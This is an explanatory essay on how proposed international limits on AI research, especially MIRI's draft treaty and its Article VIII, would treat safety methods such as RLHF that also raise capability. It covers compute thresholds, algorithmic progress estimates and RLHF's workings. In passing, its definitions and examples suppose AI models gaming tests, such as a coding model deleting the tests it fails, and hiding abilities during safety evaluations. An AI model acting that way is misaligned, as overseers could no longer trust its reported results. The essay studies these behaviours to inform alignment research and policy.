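# Alignment techniques that also raise AI capability, and how limits on AI research should treat them

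## Why limits on AI research have to deal with safety methods

Some researchers and public figures want governments to halt or slow the development of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until the public supports building superintelligence and scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, sets out one detailed plan for a halt. Its draft treaty, written for a coalition led by the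 United States and China, would limit the computing power used to train AI models and also restrict research.

Several methods that researchers developed to make AI systems safer also made them more useful. The best known is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to produce outputs that people prefer. Any law or treaty that restricts AI research has to specify whether it covers such methods.

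### How developers make a frontier model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers ("weights") that training adjusts until the network gives useful outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, divides the development process into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pretraining, they then feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has absorbed a great deal of information, but it mostly continues whatever text it receives. If asked for the boiling point of ethanol, it may produce four more chemistry questions, because in exam papers one question is often followed by another.

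Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining, the first large run. It takes less computing power than pretraining and much more human labour. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on selected examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward desirable outputs and penalise undesirable ones. RLHF bases the rewards on human preferences, while a related method bases them on answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics or programming. Developers then combine the finished model with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests and tools that let the model browse the web or run code, and release the result as a product. Running the trained model is called inference. So-called reasoning models use extra computing power during inference to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

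Developers can apply alignment techniques at almost any stage, from removing dangerous material from the data before pretraining to adding filters at the end. But much of the work of shaping a model's behaviour happens in post-training, which has also produced many of the recent gains in capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes improvements since January 2025 increasingly to post-training and to extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier improvements came largely from bigger models and more data. A team that teaches a model to refuse requests for weapon designs and a team that teaches it to solve olympiad problems may both use reinforcement learning and differ only in what they reward. A rule that named only a stage or a technique would therefore apply to both teams or to neither.

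### Why a cap on computing power is not enough

Governments can't limit only chips and leave research alone, though that would be convenient. AI chips are expensive, few companies make them, and training a frontier model takes thousands, so the draft agreement limits how much computation a training run can use. It forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither.

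Computing power is only one of three inputs to AI progress. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that if governments control computing power alone, progress continues through better data and algorithms. Researchers measure this "algorithmic progress" by how fast the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls. The draft agreement relies on an estimate of about 3× a year, from a 2024 paper with Anson Ho as first author that covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates how quickly such a rate compounds with the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) to train in 2022 and would take only about 1,000 two years later.

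The draft's two thresholds are a factor of 100 apart. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that now requires a training run at the upper limit would require only one at the lower limit after a little over four years, and runs below that limit need no permission. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips and eventually consumer computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is feasible and consider it morally undesirable in any case. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress in one step.

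Newer estimates are mostly higher than 3×, and very uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

C = k · log F + b

where k is how much capability extra computing power buys and b stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the computing power needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). For models at the frontier they found Δb = 0.297. They estimated k from three generations of LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, and got an average of 0.168. That gives exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6× a year.

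The weak point is k. One LLaMA generation on its own gives about 4× a year and another gives 20×, and the full range runs from 1× (no progress) to 50×. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, written in February 2026 for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". His best guess is around 10× a year with post-training included, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

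Other estimates are both higher and lower. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16× to 60× a year, based on the models that reached a given capability with the least computing power. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds about 1.6× when the data and model size stay fixed. The last column below shows what each rate would mean for the gap between the draft's two thresholds.

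| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Years until a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 9.8 |
| Used by Scher and colleagues | 3× | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2.0 |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | 1.7 to 1.1 |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. Some include gains from better data, and some include post-training, for which there is little public information. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which uses a rate of efficiency progress to model automated AI research, found that existing estimates of that rate differed by an order of magnitude.

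A more basic objection is that a cap on computing power might slow algorithmic progress by itself. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that the most important innovations improve efficiency mainly in large training runs. The 2024 paper implied that a decade of progress had made training 22,000 times more efficient, but for very small runs of 10^16 FLOP the gain could be as little as 20 times. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) likewise attributes advances at the frontier primarily to more computing power. If a cap prevented larger training runs, much of the measured progress could stop.

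This point makes the 3× figure a doubtful guide to what would happen under a treaty, but limiting chips alone would still not be enough. The same "secret sauce" paper, which leaves out reasoning models, finds that the computing power needed for modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000 times over the period it covers. That figure is more worrying for a treaty, because the danger is that somebody reaches a known level of capability with few chips. Researchers would also adapt. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that past innovations favoured large runs because developers kept building larger ones, and that under a lasting limit they would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. Even progress of 20 times per decade would close the hundredfold gap in about fifteen years, and the halt that Scher and colleagues have in mind could last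 decades.

Monitoring chips would also miss much of the research. Scher cites an analysis finding that around half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. The draft agreement lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

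Neither Barnett nor Scher defines which research should be limited, which leaves open whether those limits would cover safety methods. Ho gives RLHF and reasoning training as examples of software innovations that probably mattered little in small early models but a great deal in large later ones. Epoch AI's research collection *AI software progress* reports that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. Read literally, a ban on research into better algorithms would cover post-training, including RLHF.

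### Capability, alignment and elicitation

Four terms need fixing before any rule can use them.

Capability is what an AI system can do when it tries, as measured on tasks of reasoning, knowledge, coding or action. A model that gets 80 out of 100 graduate-level science questions right is more capable in that field than one that gets 40 right.

An alignment technique is a method meant to make an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. For example, if a coding model tends to delete the tests that its program fails, developers could train it by rewarding it for reporting the failures instead.

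A capability effect is any increase, caused by a safety method, in what a system can do or in how cheaply or widely people can use it. If the coding model also repairs more bugs after this training, the extra repairs are a capability effect. If a bank that would not have allowed the old model to work on its software starts using the new one, that added use is also a capability effect.

Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it already has, rather than giving it a new one. The base model that answered a chemistry question with more questions may well have stored the boiling point of ethanol, and a little fine-tuning can bring it out. A developer could argue that a method adds no capability because it only elicits what the model already has. But for users, and for anyone worried about misuse, an ability that nobody could get at before is new in practice.

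On these definitions, a method can make a model both safer and more capable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts fabricated information and flawed code among the risks of current systems. A method that makes a model write code with fewer flaws reduces one of those risks and also raises the model's coding score. A filter that blocks instructions for making a nerve agent reduces risk without changing the model's abilities, while removing dangerous biology from the training data reduces risk by taking an ability away. A larger pretraining run adds abilities and may well add risk. A regulator therefore can't infer a method's effect on capability from the fact that it improves safety, and has to look at both.

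### Two errors in drawing the line

A definition of restricted research can go wrong by restricting work that mainly reduces risk or by permitting work that mainly raises capability.

As an example of the first error, suppose a university group studies whether a model could hide its abilities during a safety test. The group trains a mid-sized model to do badly on purpose, then tries new fine-tuning methods to bring the hidden ability back. No company would pay for the resulting model, but a ban on new post-training methods for general-purpose models would still stop the work, because fine-tuning is a form of post-training. Regulators would lose a way of checking whether the test results they rely on are accurate.

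A company could run a project called "honest agents", in which staff train a model to check each step of a long programming job and report its own mistakes. The trained model might report slightly more of its mistakes but complete three times as many jobs, and the company could then use it to work on the code for its next model. An exemption for alignment research based on a project's title and stated aim would allow all of this.

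One of these errors is harder to reverse than the other. Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and once the company's method is public, no regulator can withdraw it. The university group can resume its work as soon as it gets permission, but the delay still matters. Scher and colleagues suggest, as one condition for lifting the restrictions, that the alignment field have a years-long record of solving its problems. A ban that stopped most alignment research would make that condition very hard to meet. Looser wording would help the university group, but it would also help the company unless the rule considers more about a project than its subject.

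Three kinds of rule are meant to do that. An effect test classifies research by its effect on capability and safety, so the company would have to answer for the tripled output of its model. A purpose test classifies research by what it is for, so both teams would have to show that their work serves protection. Under a licence, a regulator allows a particular team to do work that the general rule restricts, on conditions such as monitoring.

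## How draft agreements and bills treat safety research

MIRI authors have written two drafts of a treaty article that sets out which AI research a halt would restrict. One accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. The other is part of the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. Both versions are numbered Article VIII and have the same title and much the same structure. They differ in how much research must raise AI capability before the treaty covers it, and neither mentions alignment research.

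### The two versions of Article VIII

The book's *Article VIII* restricts any improvement to the methods used to create frontier models if the improvement would increase the models' capabilities or "the efficiency of AI development, deployment, or use" by any amount.

The words "deployment" and "use" extend the restriction to much safety work. Suppose a developer finds a better way to train frontier models not to invent refund policies when they answer customers. Companies could run the model with fewer staff checking its answers, and customers would need fewer attempts to get a correct one. On a literal reading, the book's version would restrict research on this method even if it didn't raise the model's score on any test of reasoning or knowledge.

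The November version restricts "only research that would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or undermine verification. Its clause on training methods covers improvements that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance" or "dramatically reduce" the computing power needed to develop such systems. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the agreement quotes this clause unchanged. Research on the refund problem would almost certainly remain legal.

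| Subject | Version published with the book | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods | Restricts any that improve capability or the efficiency of development, deployment or use | Restricts those that significantly raise capability toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing power needed |
| Training spread over many sites | Restricts all such methods, and methods optimised for consumer hardware | Restricts methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored facilities or that aim to evade the computing limits |
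| AI paradigms other than machine learning | Restricts all research | Restricts research that would materially advance toward superintelligence or undermine verification |
| AI chips | Restricts better designs and fabrication | Restricts better designs and fabrication |
| Specific applications, such as medical diagnosis | No exemption in this article | Exempt if they don't advance general capabilities |
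| Alignment research | No mention | No mention |

The exemption for applications covers little alignment research. It is meant for work on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for specific tasks. It might cover a small classifier that detects requests for weapon designs, but it would not cover a method for making a general-purpose model honest, because that method has to work on every task the model does.

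Alignment research depends instead on the word "only", which leaves free any research that neither materially advances toward superintelligence nor undermines verification. That should include most studies that examine a model without changing how anyone trains it. This protection is weaker than an exemption, because a method loses it once the method raises capability enough, however much it does for safety. Article VIII would treat two training methods with the same large effect on capability alike, even if one halved the rate at which a model conceals its failures and the other did nothing for safety. Both versions are effect tests that count only the effect on capability.

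Scher and colleagues' notes on the article are broader than the article itself. Under the notes, the ban would have to cover all research that "might" make AI more efficient to train or more capable, expressly including post-training. This is close to the book's version because it omits "significantly" and "dramatically". The article would allow a new variant of RLHF that raised a model's coding score by two points, but the notes would restrict it. The notes would not be part of the treaty, but officials would have little else to guide them, because the draft does not define "materially", "significantly" or "dramatically".

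The draft's definitions are clearer about which methods count as ways to create a frontier model. They include data curation, reinforcement learning algorithms and post-training in general, but exclude methods that leave the trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. Improving RLHF therefore counts as research into frontier training methods, unlike writing better instructions for a finished model. But the notes on Article VIII also extend the ban to algorithms used in inference, when the parameters stay fixed, so the ban could still cover some elicitation research.

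Another difficulty is that officials would have to judge research before they know its results. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the trained system, but they limit computing power because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities in advance. Article VIII requires a harder prediction, because officials would have to estimate how a line of research would affect models that nobody has built yet.

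Article IX of the draft requires each country to set up secure channels for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries" that meet the conditions for restricted research. If an alignment team found that its new training method unexpectedly tripled a model's output, the team would report the result to a national agency, which would share it with the international authority. The authors cite as precedent the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes information on certain nuclear topics secret by default, even when a private company produces it by accident.

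### What the computing limits leave open to safety researchers

Article VIII concerns research into new methods, while Article IV limits how much computation anyone can use for training, whether the method is new or old. Besides the thresholds of 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, Article IV sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. The draft counts all further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Developers have openly released the weights of many of these models, so governments can't stop people from using them, but governments could prevent large modifications.

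The times in the table are for 16 H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility. They follow from Scher and colleagues' estimate that such a cluster would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP.

| Size of training run | Time to reach the upper limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | About a week | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | About ten weeks | Approval and monitoring |
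| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Two years | Approval and monitoring for pretraining; ban on post-training |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | – | Ban, unless the authority grants a carve-out |

A week on 16 H100s is enough for a good deal of alignment research. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so a team with 10^22 FLOP could fine-tune a 70-billion-parameter model on about 24 billion tokens. Reinforcement learning would cover fewer tokens, because the model also has to generate the outputs that the team scores. The university group that studies hidden abilities could probably stay under the limit.

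Even if the group stays under the computing limit, Article VIII may still restrict its work, because the research restrictions apply separately. For example, a team that tests a new training algorithm on two chips needs no approval for the training run, but the algorithm may still be restricted research.

For runs above 10^22 FLOP, developers would have to submit all their training code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve the run in writing. The run could use only methods on an approved list, so a new alignment technique could not be used until the authority added it. Scher and colleagues would treat a novel method in such a run as evidence of restricted research.

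Under Article II, a developer that exceeds the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to create superintelligence. A laboratory could not defend such a training run by showing that it had a good purpose, such as testing a way to make models more honest.

Article IV also contains the only explicit provision for safety work. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB), the international authority that runs the agreement day to day, may grant carve-outs for "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. A developer with a carve-out could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or expect approval for a smaller run.

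This provision is too narrow to protect alignment research. Alignment techniques change how a model behaves, while evaluations only measure it. The CTB "may" grant a carve-out but is not required to. Most importantly, the carve-outs apply to the training limits in Article IV and do not lift the restrictions on research in Article VIII. MIRI describes them as covering training for "narrow safety or medical purposes", which is somewhat broader than evaluations, but a method meant to govern everything a general-purpose model does might not count as narrow.

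Other articles support particular kinds of technical work. Article VII requires the CTB to lead research into better ways to monitor chips, and requires governments to support it. Article XIII lets the CTB test models trained within the limits, and its notes mention tests for unexpected behaviour and for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better. No article gives alignment research similar support.

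Scher and colleagues nevertheless expect such research to take place. In their illustrative timeline, countries turn to alignment research once the agreement is in force, and MIRI's summary calls research into the safe design of superhuman minds "urgently needed". Its omission from the articles therefore looks like unfinished drafting, not a decision to stop the work, but it still matters because officials would apply the articles and not the timeline.

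### Who decides what is controlled and what is banned

Under both versions of Article VIII, restricted research is either controlled or banned (the November version uses "prohibited" for the stricter category). Researchers can continue controlled work, but their government must monitor it and make it available to an international Research Controls division. Governments may not conduct, fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research, and they must prevent anyone in their territory from conducting it.

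Whether a safety method is controlled or banned matters a lot. If an improved form of RLHF is controlled, a team can keep testing it under supervision, but if it is banned, a university could not even teach it to the students who might find its flaws.

Neither version gives a criterion for choosing between the two categories. Both leave that choice to the Research Controls division, which can also move the boundary between them and change the definition of restricted research. Each country sends a representative to the division. Researchers and organisations can ask it to clarify or change the rules, but Article VIII sets no deadline for a reply. Only governments can use the November draft's dispute procedure, so a researcher who disagreed with a classification would need a government to take up the case.

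In the November draft, the division is part of the CTB, and an Executive Council oversees both. The council initially has two members, the United States and China, and each can veto the CTB's decisions. If inaction would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change what counts as restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

The ordinary procedure for changing Article VIII's definitions is less clear. Article VIII refers to Article III for the process, but Article III doesn't list Article VIII among the articles whose definitions the CTB can propose to change. A final treaty would have to fix this, since alignment researchers would depend on the ordinary procedure far more than on the emergency one. An emergency change would be much easier to justify for restricting a newly discovered training trick than for allowing a safety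 experiment, because a month's delay to an experiment is hard to present as a security risk.

The vetoes could cause either of the two errors described earlier. Suppose the CTB wanted to move a method for supervising AI agents from banned to controlled. China could block the change because it suspected the method would mainly help American companies build better agents, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese method. Either government could also veto a new restriction to protect a capability project that one of its own companies had labelled as safety research.

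### Slowing development and opening up research

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) would slow AI development and make research transparent while safety work continues. Scher and colleagues' draft, by contrast, contains no general duty to publish. Controlled research goes to the CTB for review, and governments may not publish banned research.

Openness would help with safety methods that also raise capability. If the company with the "honest agents" project had to disclose its method and results, outside researchers could see that the main gain was in output rather than honesty. Other laboratories could check whether the safety gain was real and adopt the method if it was. A regulator would have a much weaker basis for its decision if it relied on the company's own description.

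Publication also spreads dangerous methods. If a published training method cut the computing power needed for a given capability, countries outside the agreement could use it, and so could anyone with a small unmonitored cluster. This is a serious problem for full publication. It is less serious for disclosure to inspectors, which the controlled category already requires, because the method stays private. However, far fewer people would then check the company's claims.

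## What RLHF does to a model

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how good each attempt was. In a video game the score can be the reward, but for most of what people want from AI, nobody knows how to write down a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. An engineer could write a simple rule that roughly describes the task, but the robot might then learn to satisfy the rule without doing what anybody wanted.

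The researchers, most of them from OpenAI and DeepMind, had people judge the robot's behaviour instead. A contractor watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second neural network learned to predict these choices, and its predictions served as the reward. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. Others had already trained smaller systems on human ratings, but this method needed human judgements on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, which made it cheap enough to use with large neural networks.

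RLHF had both a safety purpose and a capability purpose from the start. The paper's introduction states that being able to communicate people's actual objectives to AI systems would be a significant step towards preventing misalignment. It adds that a way to train on goals that are hard to specify "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly".

### The training step by step

OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in detail.

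RLHF starts with demonstrations of good answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to prompts such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Supervised fine-tuning on about 13,000 prompts taught GPT-3 to imitate these answers.

Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, so one person's work on a single prompt provides a lot of information.

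The reward model learns from these pairs. It reads a prompt x and an answer y and produces a score r(x, y). Nobody tells it what the scores should be. Instead, training relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into a probability. Chess ratings work in a similar way, because the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. If the contractor preferred answer y_w to answer y_l, the reward model's loss for a prompt with K ranked answers is

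loss = −(1 / number of pairs) · Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where the sum runs over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training minimises the average of this loss over all prompts.

Suppose a contractor prefers answer A to answer B. The loss for this pair depends on the scores that the reward model gives them:

| Score of A | Score of B | Predicted chance that people prefer A | Loss |
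|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2 | 27% | 1.31 |

Training raises A's score and lowers B's, and it changes them most when the reward model scored B above A. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1.

The scores can be no better than the judgements they are based on. OpenAI's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Reward models were 69.6% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose rankings were not in their training data.

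In the last stage, the language model answers prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. Contractors take no part in this stage. The training maximises

objective = E[r(x, y) − β · log(π_RL(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ · E[log π_RL(x)]

Here π_RL(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_SFT(y | x) is the same probability for the model that had only learned from demonstrations. E is the average over prompts and answers in the first term and over pretraining text in the second.

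The term with β penalizes the new model for moving away from the starting model. OpenAI set β to 0.02. If the new model makes each of an answer's 100 tokens twice as likely as before, the logarithm is 100 × 0.69 = 69 and the penalty is 0.02 × 69, or about 1.4, which is more than a one-point gain in the answer's score. The penalty is necessary because the reward model only roughly copies human judgement. Without it, the language model can learn to give answers that score highly but that people dislike. OpenAI found that contractors rated the results poorly both with no penalty and with one a hundred times larger.

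The γ term continues training the model on ordinary pretraining text. OpenAI added it after the first versions of InstructGPT lost some of GPT-3's abilities.

### What changed in InstructGPT

Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. On tasks such as summarization, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

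These gains took little computation compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report that the reinforcement learning run for their largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3, and that fine-tuning on demonstrations took 4.9. A petaflop/s-day is the work a computer does in a day at 10^15 operations a second. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did.

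Sixty petaflop/s-days is about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly half the threshold above which Scher and colleagues would require approval. At the speed they assume, sixteen H100s could do that much computation in under four days. The computing limits in their Article IV would not have restricted this stage of InstructGPT's training, and only the research restrictions in Article VIII could have stopped it. Frontier developers now work with much larger models, so a comparable run today could well need approval.

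RLHF made InstructGPT better at following instructions, including harmful ones, which limited its value as a safety method. OpenAI told the contractors who ranked answers for training to put helpfulness first, and the model usually did what users asked. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave tips, while GPT-3 only produced a list of similar questions. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3, but when told to be offensive, it produced more. Training a model to refuse requires different preference data, which OpenAI left to later work.

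### The alignment tax

InstructGPT's first versions did worse than GPT-3 on several standard benchmarks. Researchers call it an alignment tax when making a model behave better lowers its performance. Ouyang and colleagues worried that a high tax would lead people to use unaligned but more capable models.

The γ term mixes pretraining text into the reinforcement learning to reduce the tax. The scores below are for models given a few worked examples in the prompt. The first three columns show models with 175 billion parameters.

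| Benchmark | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text | Same, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | 58.3 |
| DROP (passages that require counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 27.7 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 55.9 |

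When the prompt included examples, the extra text removed most of the alignment tax. Without examples, more of the tax remained, and the final model scored 15.2 on DROP, against 27.5 for GPT-3. These results are for one family of models in 2022 and do not establish how much capability a current model loses through RLHF.

The contractors preferred the small model's answers to those of the full-sized GPT-3, but the last column shows that the small model did much worse on all four benchmarks. RLHF had made it more useful for the everyday requests of OpenAI's customers, most of which were for open-ended writing or ideas, but had not given it the larger model's abilities. A regulator who measured capability by user preference would greatly overestimate how much RLHF had added.

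### New ability or better access to an old one

A base model might already have the abilities it shows after RLHF. Researchers can check by giving the base model better prompts, or by letting it try many times and seeing whether it ever gets the right answer. If either works, the training mainly elicited an existing ability.

The usual measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

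Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score on single attempts while reducing the range of problems it can solve. For example, a base model might solve each of two test problems in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 2% to 45%. With 128 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 92% of problems on average, while the trained model can't get above 50% because it never solves the second problem.

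*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in real models. The study covered reinforcement learning on answers that a computer can check, not RLHF, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

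A model with 128 attempts could guess the right number. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one of these answers had valid reasoning. Guessing is also very unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

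Later work mostly supports the view that reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 GSM8K problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning but solved after it. The base model solved each of them within 64 attempts. Prompting can also bring out these abilities. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a base model can do almost as well as its trained counterpart if researchers choose the first two tokens of its answer.

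Another possibility is that reinforcement learning teaches a model to finish in time. Developers usually limit the length of an answer, and a model that reaches the limit before finishing gets no credit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 trained models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. On one group of problems where training had helped under a limit of 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%.

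Yang also counted the problems that the trained model could solve but the starting model had failed in all eight attempts, then subtracted the reverse cases. The net gain was at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four test sets. With more attempts, the starting model could probably have solved some of these problems too. When Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, 3.5% held up. But this is a preprint by a single author, and the starting models had already learned to reason at length before the reinforcement learning.

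*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a training method that does seem to add ability. The method finds problems at the edge of what the base model can solve, provides teacher guidance on these and harder problems, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what the model has learned. This raised scores for base models from three families, both with one attempt per problem and with 256. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* concludes that sustained training can also add modest improvements in reasoning, and Yang cites a 2025 study in which prolonged training expanded the set of problems a model could solve.

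Much of the new ability in the curriculum study may have come from the teacher model. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's outputs, can add new reasoning patterns where ordinary reinforcement learning did not. The source of the ability hardly matters to a regulator, because the finished model has it either way.

The evidence so far favours elicitation for short training runs on models of moderate size. It is much less informative about the long runs at frontier companies. It also leaves the question open for RLHF, because all of these studies concern answers that a computer or an answer key can mark as right or wrong.

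In the InstructGPT paper, two authors each spent an hour searching for text to put before a request so that GPT-3 would follow it. With the better of their prompts, GPT-3's answers lost to those of InstructGPT, which was trained with RLHF, 71% of the time instead of 85%. GPT-3 could also answer questions about computer code if people prompted it carefully enough. Prompting thus recovered some of what RLHF had achieved, which suggests that part of the gain came from drawing out abilities GPT-3 already had.

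Prompts didn't recover all the gains from training. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, OpenAI told GPT-3 to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. By an automatic measure, the share of true answers rose from 28% to 57%, but the share that were both true and informative fell from 25% to 23%. InstructGPT reached 69% on this stricter measure without the instruction. GPT-3 may still have had the knowledge, and repeated attempts might have brought it out, but the InstructGPT paper reports no such test.

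RLHF as OpenAI used it in 2022 probably drew out abilities the model already had much more than it added new ones. The training run was small compared with pretraining, a penalty kept the model close to its starting point, and most benchmark scores in the table above stayed level or fell.

### RLHF under the two versions of Article VIII

A company that used RLHF exactly as OpenAI did in 2022 would not be doing restricted research under either version, though limits on training could still apply. But suppose RLHF were new, GPT-3 counted as a frontier model, and a regulator had to classify the InstructGPT project.

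The version of *Article VIII* published with the book would restrict RLHF because that version covers any improvement in the efficiency of use. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3, even though the InstructGPT model had less than 1% as many parameters. The computation needed for each token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so a company could serve its customers at a small fraction of the cost. The restriction would apply even if OpenAI proved that GPT-3 already had every ability InstructGPT showed, because the training would still make those abilities more efficient to use. In the two-problem example, the base model needs 50 attempts on average to solve a problem that the trained model solves in about 1.1.

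The version by Scher and colleagues would probably permit the project, because it covers large gains in capability or in the efficiency of development, but not making models cheaper to use. RLHF let a small model replace one over a hundred times larger, but benchmark scores show that the small model was still much less capable. The replacement is therefore not good evidence that RLHF made development more efficient, though an official might argue that it is. An official who followed the stricter notes on the article could still restrict the project.

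Reinforcement learning on checkable answers is a harder case under the November version. If a new method raises a model's score from 2% to 45% with one attempt but doesn't raise it with 128 attempts, officials have to decide which score measures "capabilities", because the draft doesn't specify a number of attempts.

| Result of a new training method | Version published with the book | November version |
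|---|---|---|
| People prefer the answers, but test scores stay the same | Restricted if use becomes more efficient | Permitted |
| The model succeeds far more often in one attempt, but the base model succeeds with many | Restricted | Depends on how many attempts count |
| The model solves problems that the base model can't solve in any realistic number of attempts | Restricted | Restricted if the gain is significant and leads toward superintelligence |

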